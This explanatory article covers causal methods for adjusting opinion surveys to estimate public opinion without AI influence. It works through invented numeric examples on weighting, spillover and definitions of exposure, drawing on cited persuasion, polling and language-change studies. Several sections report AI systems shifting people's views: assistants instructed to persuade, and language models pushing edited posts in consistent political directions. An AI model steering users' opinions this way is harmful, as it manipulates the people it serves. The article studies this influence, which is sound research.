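# Causal assumptions behind adjusting opinion data for AI influence

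## Opinion data, AI users, and how adjustment works

Opinion surveys report the share of a sample who give each answer. Many respondents now use AI systems, such as chatbots, that discuss politics, summarise the news and help with writing, which may have changed some people's opinions. Adjusting opinion data for AI influence means estimating from a survey what the shares would have been if nobody had been exposed. Exposure means contact with AI output that could affect an opinion, and each analysis must define which contact counts. Users are people the survey records as exposed under that definition, and non-users are those it records as unexposed.

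A person's no-AI opinion is the opinion they would hold if unexposed. A population's no-AI opinion distribution is the share of people who would give each answer if nobody were exposed. Once part of the population uses AI, surveys cannot measure this distribution directly, so researchers have to infer it, mostly from the answers of non-users. The methods for this come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under other conditions. Epidemiologists and economists have long used them to study medicines and training schemes. Applying them to AI and public opinion has been proposed but is not established practice.

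### Who wants a no-AI opinion distribution

One interested group is researchers who want to know how far AI has moved public opinion. Experiments show that a conversation with AI can change people's views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Among the people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at the follow-up.

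It is hard to infer an effect on a whole country from this result. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, the AI systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants had signed up for a study. Outside an experiment, people choose whether to use AI at all, may use it every day, and mostly ask it about other things. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. To measure AI's effect on a country, a researcher would ideally compare public opinion as it is with public opinion as it would be without AI. A simulation makes this comparison easy. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who influence one another over a network, and compares the long-run average opinion when 60% of them have adopted AI with the average when none have. The average always shifted in the direction of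 the AI's bias, most strongly where opinion was almost evenly balanced and the AI favoured the minority. In a real country where people use AI, researchers can't observe what opinion would have been without it. Field studies of the kind that *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reviews can follow conversations over long periods and show people's perspectives shifting, but opinion also shifts for reasons unrelated to AI.

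Developers have a different use for the figure. Some want a model to reproduce the spread of views in a population, a goal that Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) named distributional pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model meets this goal if it is as likely to give each answer to a question as the population is. If 30% of a country's adults oppose a road toll, the model should oppose it in about 30 of every 100 responses. Such a model would be useful for trying out survey questions or simulating a population. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that the goal has no meaning until someone chooses the target population.

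The target usually comes from surveys, and developers can train a model to match the survey's results directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small language model on questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of US adults. On one question, 53.8% of respondents said that increasing spending on education should be a top priority for the federal government. Jo's training procedure penalises the model for any departure from the survey's shares. Before training, the average distance between the model's answers and the survey's was 0.22, on a measure that accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. On questions held back from training, the trained model's average distance was 0.13.

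If earlier AI systems have moved respondents' answers by five points, a model trained on the resulting shares learns the moved figure and repeats it to its own users. Polls taken before chatbots were widely used avoid this problem, but they become outdated. Developers also collect ratings by asking people which of two model responses they prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat these ratings as samples of a population's preferences, so the same worry applies to them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, stress that the human shares are estimates that depend on question wording, survey weights, and the time and context of collection. That context includes whether respondents had been using AI.

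Several authors have described the loop that this creates. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) holds that relationships between people and AI shape people's preferences, so that alignment has "a non-stationary target". Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most alignment work takes preferences as fixed and external to the system, when AI systems help to form them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the loop into equations. Each user has values V, and the user's personal assistant keeps a model M of those values, which it updates as a moving average:

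M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

where λ is the speed at which the assistant learns. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards M, by an amount α(M − V) at each step, where α is the strength of its influence. Suppose that a user's position on some scale is 0.6, the assistant's record of it is 0.4, and α is 0.1. The pull is then 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.02, and if nothing else acts on the user the position falls to 0.58. The assistant's next updates draw on a value that the assistant itself has shifted.

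In this model, AI pulls users towards their own past opinions. It can therefore make observed opinion differ from what it would have been without AI by preventing a change, without trying to persuade anyone. The model is theoretical, assumes that everybody has an assistant, and does not estimate how strong the pull is in practice.

A developer need not prefer the no-AI distribution, because some of the changes AI causes may be worth keeping. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), US participants discussed policy proposals with six AI models. The study compared the results with Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and argues in small groups. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts after talking to AI were positively associated with the shifts after deliberation. A developer who removed all AI influence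 from the data would remove that kind of change too. Wu and Bodhwani ask evaluators to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it, and training on a no-AI distribution is a deliberate transformation. It addresses the concern that AI systems are learning from their own influence, but it does not show whether the resulting views are better.

Most remedies in this literature concern the AI systems. Kanwal and Tran want to govern how AI influences preference formation, and Tomašev and colleagues favour alignment that adapts as circumstances change. Adjustment changes the opinion data instead of the systems.

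### Potential outcomes

Statisticians set up the problem with potential outcomes, which are the answers one person would give under different conditions. For a question with two possible answers, support and oppose, Y(1) is the answer a person would give if exposed to AI, and Y(0) is the answer the same person would give if unexposed. Y(0) is therefore the no-AI opinion, and the effect of AI on the person is the difference between the two answers.

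We can only ever observe one of a person's two potential answers, Y(1) with AI use or Y(0) without it. Suppose a woman who uses a chatbot every day says in a survey that she supports a policy. Her Y(1) is support. Her Y(0) may also be support, in which case AI has made no difference to her answer, or it may be oppose, in which case AI has changed it. No question put to her that day can reveal which is true, because she cannot both have used AI up to then and not have used it. For a non-user, the survey shows Y(0), and Y(1) stays hidden.

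Experimenters address this by assigning exposure at random. In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI persuader or have the neutral chat. Apart from chance differences, the two groups were alike in age, politics and everything else, so the control group's average could stand in for the other group's missing Y(0) answers. In an ordinary survey, people have decided for themselves whether to use AI. If users are younger than non-users, or differ in some other way that matters for opinion, the non-users' average is a poor substitute for the users' missing Y(0) answers.

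In adjustment, the analyst tries to correct for differences between users and non-users after the fact by comparing users with similar non-users. The analyst divides the population into strata, which are groups of people who are alike on the variables being adjusted for, such as people in the same age group. Within each stratum, the analyst uses the non-users' answers to estimate what the users would have said if they had not used AI.

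### An invented survey of 10,000 adults

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 adults, everyone answers a survey about a policy, so there is no sampling error. Half the adults are younger and half are older. AI users make up 80% of the younger adults and 20% of the older adults. Without AI, 60% of the younger adults and 40% of the older adults would support the policy, with no difference between users and non-users within each age group. AI raises support among users by 10 percentage points.

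| Group | People | Support without AI | Support in the survey | Supporters in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 4,000 | 60% | 70% | 2,800 |
| Younger non-users | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 600 |
| Older users | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 500 |
| Older non-users | 4,000 | 40% | 40% | 1,600 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 50% | 55% | 5,500 |

A real analyst would not have the third column for users. The task is to recover its bottom figure, 50%, from the other columns.

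The unadjusted survey result is 55%, which is 5 points too high because AI has added 10 points among users, who are half of the population. A researcher studying AI's present effect on public opinion would want to report this 5-point gap.

The simplest correction is to drop the AI users. That leaves 5,000 people, of whom 2,200 support the policy. The resulting figure of 44% is 6 points too low, a slightly larger error than leaving the data unadjusted. The remaining answers are all no-AI opinions, but four in five of the people who gave them are older, compared with one in two in the whole population. A model trained to match the 44% would represent a country much older than the real one. The age mix also distorts a direct comparison of the two groups. Support is 22 points higher among users (66%) than non-users (44%), but AI accounts for only 10 of those points. The other 12 would exist without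 AI because the users are mostly young.

Weighting deals with this by counting each non-user as more than one person, so that the non-users match the population's mix of strata. Of the 5,000 younger adults, 1,000 are non-users, so each younger non-user counts as 5,000 / 1,000 = 5 people. Each older non-user counts as 5,000 / 4,000 = 1.25 people. The 600 supporters among younger non-users become 3,000, and the 1,600 among older non-users become 2,000. That makes 5,000 supporters in a weighted total of 10,000, or 50%, which is the right answer.

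The weight is one divided by the probability of being a non-user in that stratum, which is 1/0.2 for the younger adults and 1/0.8 for the older ones, so the method is usually called inverse probability weighting. Pollsters use a similar method, poststratification weighting, when too few people from some group answer a survey. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend it for datasets of human preferences because they see building such a dataset as similar to conducting a survey. Poststratification makes up for people missing from the sample, whereas here everyone is in the sample and the weights make up for answers that AI may have altered.

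Regression adjustment reaches the same figure by prediction. The analyst fits a model to the observed answers, uses it to predict the users' no-AI opinions, and averages over the population. In this example the model needs only the non-users' rate of support in each age group, 60% for the younger and 40% for the older. It predicts that 2,400 of the 4,000 younger users and 400 of the 1,000 older users would have supported the policy without AI. Adding the 2,200 non-users who support it gives 5,000 supporters out of 10,000, or 50%.

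A shorter calculation uses Wu and Bodhwani's general rule that a population's share for any answer is the average of its groups' shares, weighted by group size, provided that the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone. Replacing each age group's overall rate with the rate among its non-users gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%.

When analysts adjust for a single variable with two values, weighting and regression adjustment give the same estimate. Real analyses adjust for education, region, party and many other variables at once, which soon creates too many strata to tabulate, so the analyst has to rely on a statistical model. Weighting needs a model of who uses AI, which gives the probabilities used to calculate the weights, while regression adjustment needs a model of how opinion varies with people's characteristics. Either model may be wrong, so the two estimates can disagree.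 Some analysts combine both models in a doubly robust estimate, which is accurate in large samples if at least one of the models is correct.

### Shares and individuals

Both methods recover a distribution of opinions, but they cannot show which respondents changed their minds or how many did. Of the 4,000 younger users, 2,400 would support the policy without AI and 2,800 support it now, a net gain of 400. AI may have persuaded 400 opponents and changed nobody else's answer. The totals would be the same if it had persuaded all 1,600 opponents and turned 1,200 of the 2,400 supporters against the policy. AI could therefore have changed the answers of anywhere between 400 and 2,800 younger users. The same reasoning gives a range of 100 to 900 for the older users.

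Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, face a similar limit with preference data. When a dataset doesn't identify who made each choice, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same shares of people choosing each option. They therefore train their system to match those shares rather than reconstruct each person's preferences. This loses little for a developer who only wants the spread of views.

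Finding out whose opinions changed requires questioning the same people more than once. Hewitt and colleagues did this and found that individual participants' ratings on US political issues moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 between the start and end of the study. About 44% of those who had discussed these issues said the conversation had changed their views. Repeated questioning still does not show both potential outcomes for each person, because people's answers drift over time regardless of what happens between surveys. Hewitt and colleagues therefore assigned a quarter of the participants to talk to the AI about travel, to separate the effect of discussing the policy from changes that had other causes.

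The adjusted figure of 50% is correct because the invented population meets four conditions:

- Consistency: the recorded exposure status corresponds to a definite condition, so a non-user's answer is that person's no-AI opinion.
- No interference: one person's AI use does not affect another person's opinion.
- Ignorability: within each stratum, users and non-users would have the same distribution of opinions if none were exposed.
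- Positivity: every stratum in the population contains some non-users.

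## What opinion without AI could mean

"Without AI" can mean that one person doesn't use AI or that nobody does. Suppose a woman stops using her chatbot while her colleagues, her newspaper and the people she follows online keep using theirs. Her opinion may differ from the one she would hold if nobody used AI, because other people's use can still affect her, an effect known as interference.

With interference, a person's answer depends on other people's AI use as well as their own. Y(0, now) is the answer a person would give if they did not use AI but everyone else used it as they do now. Y(0, none) is the answer they would give if nobody used AI. The no-AI opinion distribution consists of Y(0, none) answers, but a non-user who fills in a survey today gives Y(0, now). Without interference, the two answers are the same and Y(0) can stand for both. With interference, comparing users with non-users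 shows at most what each user would think if they alone did not use AI.

### The example with spillover

In the first version of the 10,000-person example, AI affected only the people who used it. Suppose instead that other people's AI use has raised support among non-users by 4 points, to 64% for younger people and 44% for older people. Support among users is still 70% and 50%, and support in a society without AI would still be 60% and 40%.

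| Group | People | Support if nobody used AI | Support in the survey | Supporters in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 4,000 | 60% | 70% | 2,800 |
| Younger non-users | 1,000 | 60% | 64% | 640 |
| Older users | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 500 |
| Older non-users | 4,000 | 40% | 44% | 1,760 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 50% | 57% | 5,700 |

Weighting the non-users to match the population's age mix gives 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 44% = 54%. Regression adjustment also gives 54%. A researcher would conclude that AI had raised support by 3 points, from 54% to 57%, when the actual increase was 7 points. The missing 4 points are the spillover, which has reached both users and non-users. Using AI adds another 6 points for the users, who are half the population, so the adjusted estimate is 3 points.

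The researcher could not detect the interference from the survey, even with a larger sample. The answers would look the same in a country with no interference where 64% of younger adults and 44% of older adults supported the policy.

The 54% averages the answers that each of the 10,000 people would give if they were the only one to abstain. Those conditions cannot all hold at once, so the figure also does not describe any society that could exist. Dropping the users without weighting gives 48%, which happens to be closer to the true 50%. The age mix of the non-users lowers the estimate by 6 points and the spillover raises it by 4, so the two errors partly cancel.

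### How AI reaches people who do not use it

In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI tools. Ambient exposure comes from the surroundings, as when an algorithm ranks the news feed of somebody who has never opened a chatbot. Parikh and colleagues warn that one person's use can change what their peers see, which violates the assumption of no interference. They propose a framework for studying health and don't estimate the size of this spillover. People who read AI summaries in search results but report no AI use also have ambient exposure.

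Conversation is the most direct way for AI to reach a non-user. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 people in October 2022 and paired opponents on US gun regulation for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3, a language model, suggested more polite or understanding ways for one partner to phrase their messages, and participants accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. The assistant made people more willing to respect their political opponents. The effect was clearest in the other partner, who read the messages but had no assistant, and whom a survey about personal use would record as a non-user. Attitudes to gun policy did not change, but the assistant was designed to change the tone of messages, not their content. The experiment therefore shows spillover on one kind of attitude but does not estimate the effect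 of an AI system that changes people's arguments.

Chatbots can also change how their users later talk to other people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. Of those whose chatbot argued against them, 59% changed their position, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot gave both sides. Participants whose chatbot had always agreed with them later expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the person, compared with 31% for those whose chatbot had opposed them. The person was a research assistant following a script, so the study could not measure any effect on the views of a real conversation partner.

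Ideas from a machine can spread beyond the people who interact with it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people play a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses for larger gains later. They divided the players into populations of five generations, and each player after the first generation learned by copying someone from the previous one. In 15 populations, the first generation included three machines that had learned the best strategy. In nine of these, people used it in every later generation, including the last, four generations after the machines. In the 15 populations without machines, only one of the 600 people discovered it. Players saw one another's average scores, so they could easily tell that the strategy worked. Opinions have no score, so they may not spread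 in the same way.

People who don't use AI still read text it has written. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any AI use, so most readers could not have reported this exposure to AI in a survey.

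AI text is even more common on the web as a whole. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. They used more than 5 million pages and corrected for their detectors' errors. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. These figures count every page equally, regardless of how many people read it, and a person can read an AI-written page without changing their mind.

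Social media posts combine reading and conversation, because people write in response to what they have read. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* both measures and simulates this process. For the measurements, nine language models were told to improve or draft posts on contested topics while keeping the original meaning. The models still pushed posts in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

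The simulation uses a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, but the opinions are artificial. Each simulated person starts with an opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions in the posts they read, some of which AI has edited. The average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias, which is how far the AI would move people's starting opinions by editing each of them once. For a simpler case, in which AI edits everyone's posts and all people are equally stubborn and equally influential, the paper derives a formula for this multiplier:

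(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where λ is the weight that people give to their starting opinion, and m is the weight that the AI's edit gives to the writer's opinion, with the rest going to the AI's own position. If λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. A one-off bias of 3 points would then shift average opinion by 5.7 points. The growth occurs because readers absorb an edited post and write slightly shifted posts of their own, which the AI shifts again.

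The simulation is an extreme example of how adjustment can miss AI's influence. The AI's edits change what other people read but not the writer's own opinion, and the simulation assigns AI use at random. Users and non-users should therefore end up with nearly the same average opinion, so an analyst who compared them would find almost no effect, however far AI had moved the whole network.

### Changed vocabulary

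The best evidence that AI has changed how a whole population communicates concerns individual words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) searched 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted talk for words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". The study estimated how often speakers would have used each word if ChatGPT had not appeared, based on words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose earlier use had followed a similar path. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 7% below it in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was clear for only 13.

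A smaller study found a similar result with a simpler before-and-after comparison. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) analysed 22.1 million words from unscripted science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after 2022 and 6 became less common, a moderate increase overall. Synonyms of these words showed no clear trend. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

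Neither study separates speakers by whether they use AI, so the increase could come entirely from people who do. Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" where others might say "cup". When participants later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that users carry AI's words into their own speech. Yakura and colleagues show only in a simulation that the words then pass to people who have had no contact with AI.

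A word such as "delve" also expresses no political position, so its spread is weak evidence that opinions spread the same way. Its decline from mid-2024 suggests a further complication. In science and technology podcasts, its use ended up 15% below the estimate. By then the media had discussed the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less.

If opinions rebounded like this, the error in the 10,000-person example would change direction. Suppose non-users reacted against AI and their support fell by 4 points, to 56% and 36%. The survey would show 53% and weighting would give 46%. The researcher would report that AI had raised support by 7 points, when the actual increase was 3.

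### Measuring the spillover

None of these studies measures how much other people's AI use has changed non-users' opinions on a policy. To find out, researchers would have to compare non-users who have different amounts of AI use around them. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains the same problem in vaccine research, where vaccinating some people also changes the risk for others. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in one town misses the protection that both groups get from their neighbours.

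The problem is unmanageable without further assumptions. If 10,000 people each either use AI or do not, there are 2^10,000 possible patterns of use, and a person could in principle answer differently under each one. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* summarises the framework of Hudgens and Halloran (2008), who assumed partial interference, meaning that people affect others in their own group, such as a town, but nobody outside it.

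Aronow and Samii (2017) simplify the problem with an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces everyone's pattern of use to the few facts that matter to a given person. Under such a rule, a person's opinion might depend only on whether they use AI and on what share of their town does. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, made a similar assumption, allowing a person's outcome to depend on their own treatment and on the proportion of treated households in their village.

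Hudgens and Halloran define four effects, which can be worked out for the example with spillover:

| Effect | Comparison | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Using AI today, against not using it today | 6 points |
| Indirect (spillover) | Not using AI today, against not using it in a society without AI | 4 points |
| Total | Using AI today, against not using it in a society without AI | 10 points |
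| Overall | Average opinion today, against average opinion in a society without AI | 7 points |

Comparing users with similar non-users gives only the direct effect. The Honduras researchers measured the other effects by randomising twice. They first randomly assigned each village a proportion of households to treat, then randomly chose which households to treat. They measured the spillover by comparing untreated people in treated villages with people in villages that had no treatment.

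Researchers can hardly assign AI use to whole towns, but they could compare towns where adoption already differs. Suppose half the adults in one town use AI, and weighting its non-users gives an estimate of 54% support. In a similar town where a quarter use AI, the estimate is 52%. If the estimate falls by 2 points for every 25-point drop in adoption, it would be 50% in a town with no AI use, which is the right answer.

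This calculation only works if the towns would have held the same opinions without AI. Towns with high adoption probably have younger and more educated residents, so differences between towns need to be adjusted for as carefully as differences between people. The calculation also assumes a straight-line relationship between adoption and opinion, which matters because there may be no town left where nobody uses AI. If spillover began only once adoption passed a quarter, the towns would show 54% and 50%, and extending the line to zero adoption would give 46%.

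Partial interference is the hardest requirement to meet, because national newspapers and social media reach every town. Parikh and colleagues note that a single model update can change what millions of people see wherever they live. Suppose that 2 of the 4 points of spillover in the first town came from national media and the other 2 came from local people. The second town would then get 2 points from national media and 1 from local people, and would show 53%. Extending the line to zero adoption would give 52%, because comparing towns cannot detect an influence that is the same in all of them.

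Grouping people by their online contacts instead of by town does not solve this. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* notes that when each person's group is their nearest neighbours in a network, the groups overlap, and randomising in two stages may not be feasible. It also notes that such designs may need several study sites to include enough separate groups.

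Comparing periods can capture influences that reach everyone. Yakura and colleagues compared podcast speech as a whole before and after ChatGPT's release, so their estimate includes words that speakers picked up from one another. The method requires comparison words whose use ChatGPT has not affected, and they acknowledge that it may have affected those too. A study of opinion would need survey questions whose answers AI had not affected but had previously followed the same trend as answers to the question of interest. Few such questions may exist if AI discusses every topic.

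### What people would do instead of using AI

Even if only one person goes without AI, the analyst must specify what that person would do instead. A man who asks a chatbot about a policy might otherwise use a search engine, ask his brother, or never look into it. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about persuasion. To estimate AI's effect on society from the effect of one conversation, researchers need to know how often AI replaces other persuasion and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have encountered none.

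The answer can change the result a lot. In the original example, without spillover, the survey showed 55% support. Suppose a search engine would have raised users' support by 6 points, and talking to friends and family would have lowered it by 4.

| What users would do instead | Younger users | Older users | Whole population | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 50% | +5 points |
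| Use a search engine | 66% | 46% | 53% | +2 points |
| Ask friends and family | 56% | 36% | 48% | +7 points |

Weighting gives 50% in all three cases because the non-users' answers are the same in each. That is correct only if users would have done nothing without AI. Weighting assumes that users would have done whatever similar non-users do now, but people who start using chatbots because they are curious about politics might well have searched for the same information, while non-users of the same age may not. Experimenters can set the alternative, as in trials that compare chatbots with internet search, but a survey of users and non-users doesn't specify what users would have done instead.

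What would replace AI also depends on whether one person or everyone stops using it. Someone who stops today and uses a search engine instead will be searching a web where about a quarter of pages contain AI text. If nobody had ever used AI, the same search would lead to pages written by people. Institutions would also need alternatives. A local newspaper that uses AI to write its weather reports might otherwise pay a reporter to write them or not print them at all.

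The meaning of "opinion without AI" also depends on when the absence of AI begins. If everyone stopped using AI tomorrow, some of the opinions it had already changed would not change back, so public opinion would differ from that of a society that never had AI. It is hard to say what that society would think about some questions, such as whether governments should regulate chatbots.

### Whether opinion without AI is more authentic

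The no-AI distribution may not be what people really think. Kanwal and Tran review evidence from psychology, economics and sociology that people form their preferences by interacting with tools, media and one another. If this is right, people without AI would still have opinions shaped by television, search rankings and friends. Kanwal and Tran would judge an influence by whether people endorse its results on reflection and whether it is free of manipulation, and influences other than AI can fail those tests.

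A stronger reason to want the no-AI distribution, which does not depend on authenticity, is that AI could push many people in the same direction. Friends, newspapers and broadcasters pull people in many directions, but a few companies supply most AI systems, and *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* found that language models from different developers had largely similar biases. A developer might reasonably want training data from before so many people consulted such similar sources, even if their earlier opinions were no wiser. But this concern is about AI's influence on a whole society, so the developer would need the figure for a society without AI, which is 50%, and weighting the non-users gives 54%.

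## What counts as exposure to AI

Even without interference, adjustment can fail if the survey puts people in the wrong group, or if "exposed" and "unexposed" do not describe anything definite. Consistency is the assumption that neither happens. Let A be a person's recorded status, 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and let Y be the answer they give in the survey. Consistency requires

Y = A × Y(1) + (1 − A) × Y(0)

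so a user's answer is their Y(1) and a non-user's answer is their Y(0). This can be false. If reading AI-written text in search results counts as exposure, a woman who does so every day but tells the survey that she doesn't use AI is not giving her Y(0). A man who uses a chatbot only to correct his spelling has no single Y(1), because he might answer differently if he used it to argue about tax.

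The woman's case is the more serious one for estimating the no-AI distribution, because that estimate uses only the non-users' answers and so requires every non-user to be unexposed. How the users use AI doesn't affect the estimate, so weighting returns 50% in the 10,000-person example regardless. Differences in how people use AI do matter if we interpret the gap between 55% and 50% as "the effect of AI". The 5 points are an average over the ways these people used AI at the time of the survey, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a country where people use it differently.

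### Who counts as unexposed

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they used AI chatbots, and 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them. An analyst could reasonably define exposure by either question, or by several others.

| Contact that counts as exposure | Exposed | Unexposed |
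|---|---|---|
| Reading AI summaries in search results | 60% | 30% (10% not sure) |
| Using a chatbot at all | 49% | 51% |
| Using a chatbot daily | 24% | 76% |
| Getting news from a chatbot | 13% | 87% |
| Using a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | 92% |

The last row comes from a separate October 2026 survey, described in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

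A narrower definition of exposure leaves more AI contact among the people it classes as unexposed. If exposure means getting news from a chatbot, about 40% of the unexposed use chatbots for something else. If it means daily use, a third of the unexposed use chatbots less often. A narrow definition can suit a researcher who wants to know what people would think if they stopped getting news from chatbots but kept using AI in every other way. The 87% who don't get news from chatbots are the right comparison group for that question, but the answer is not the distribution of opinion without AI. A developer who wants opinions free of AI influence has to count as exposure every contact with AI that could affect those opinions.

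Small changes in a question's wording also move people between the groups. Pew Research Center (2026) asked "Do you ever use" a chatbot, while its 2024 survey asked "Have you ever used" one. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up counts as a user under the old wording but probably not under the new. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which one-third of Americans had never used a chatbot. If both surveys are about right, roughly one adult in six has used a chatbot but doesn't use one now. It isn't obvious whether to group these people with users or non-users. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, part of AI's effect remained at the follow-up, so past users may still hold opinions that AI has changed.

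Questions about news show how much the answer options matter. In August 2025, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* offered four options. Only 2% of adults said they got news from chatbots often, 7% said sometimes and 16% said rarely, so 25% had at least some exposure. Six months later, the survey asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question, and those who said yes made up 13% of adults. Chatbot use was growing over this period, so the share probably fell because many people who would have chosen "rarely" said no when the only other option was yes.

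Daily use is also hard to measure. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put daily chatbot use at 11% in the summer of 2026, less than half the 24% in the February survey. AP-NORC asked how people get information about the government, which probably explains most of the difference.

Estimates of election use vary the most. In Van Green's survey, 8% of adults said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that in May, 15% of registered voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. The highest estimate comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and researchers from the Carter Center, reported in Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*. In that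 survey, 40% had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier, and 25% had used it to learn about candidates. Some of the difference between 8% and 40% may be real growth as the vote approached. Asking about particular tasks also reminds people of uses they would not think of as looking for election information, such as checking when the polls open. An analyst who used the 8% figure could be treating about a third of the country as unexposed when the other survey would count them as exposed.

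AI summaries in search results are the easiest kind of exposure to miss, because people see them without seeking them out. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29% of Americans named chatbots as the technology that first came to mind when they thought of AI, while 3% named search engines. Many people who read AI summaries will therefore probably be counted as non-users in a survey whose only question is "Do you use AI?" The summaries can also replace other reading. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* describes an earlier study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared and 15% of the time when it did not. The summaries may not account for the whole difference, because the searches that produce them may be easier to answer.

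The February survey's totals imply that at least about a fifth of chatbot non-users read summaries. Even if all of the 49% of adults who use chatbots also read summaries, the other 11% of adults who read them must be non-users, which is 11 of every 51 non-users. If reading summaries were unrelated to using chatbots, the share would be 60%. The true figure is probably between these, since people who like one AI product are likely to accept another. Under a definition that counts both kinds of contact, at most 30% of American adults are clearly unexposed.

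### How much of the contact is political

Most chatbot use has no obvious bearing on people's political opinions. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used AI classifiers to look for political content in 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets and found it in 3.9% of them. The share was 3.3% in WildChat, whose users agreed to release their conversations in return for access to a ChatGPT service, and 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, which comes from a site where visitors compare models. It was 18.7% in ShareChat, which contains conversations people chose to make public.

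None of these is a random sample of AI users, and the gap between 3.3% and 18.7% shows how much the result depends on how conversations enter a dataset. Zu's definition of politics is also broad. It includes asking how a benefit works or drafting a complaint to a public agency, and elections and voting made up only 4.8% of the political conversations in WildChat. In a comparison with human coders on 3,000 messages, Zu's classifier caught 92% of the messages the humans considered political, but the humans disagreed with 23% of those it labelled political. These errors make the 3.9% figure more likely to overstate than understate how often users bring up politics.

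Zu's figure may understate exposure because Zu classified users' messages rather than the models' replies, which are what users are exposed to. Someone who asks why their heating bill has gone up hasn't necessarily raised a political subject, but the reply may discuss energy policy.

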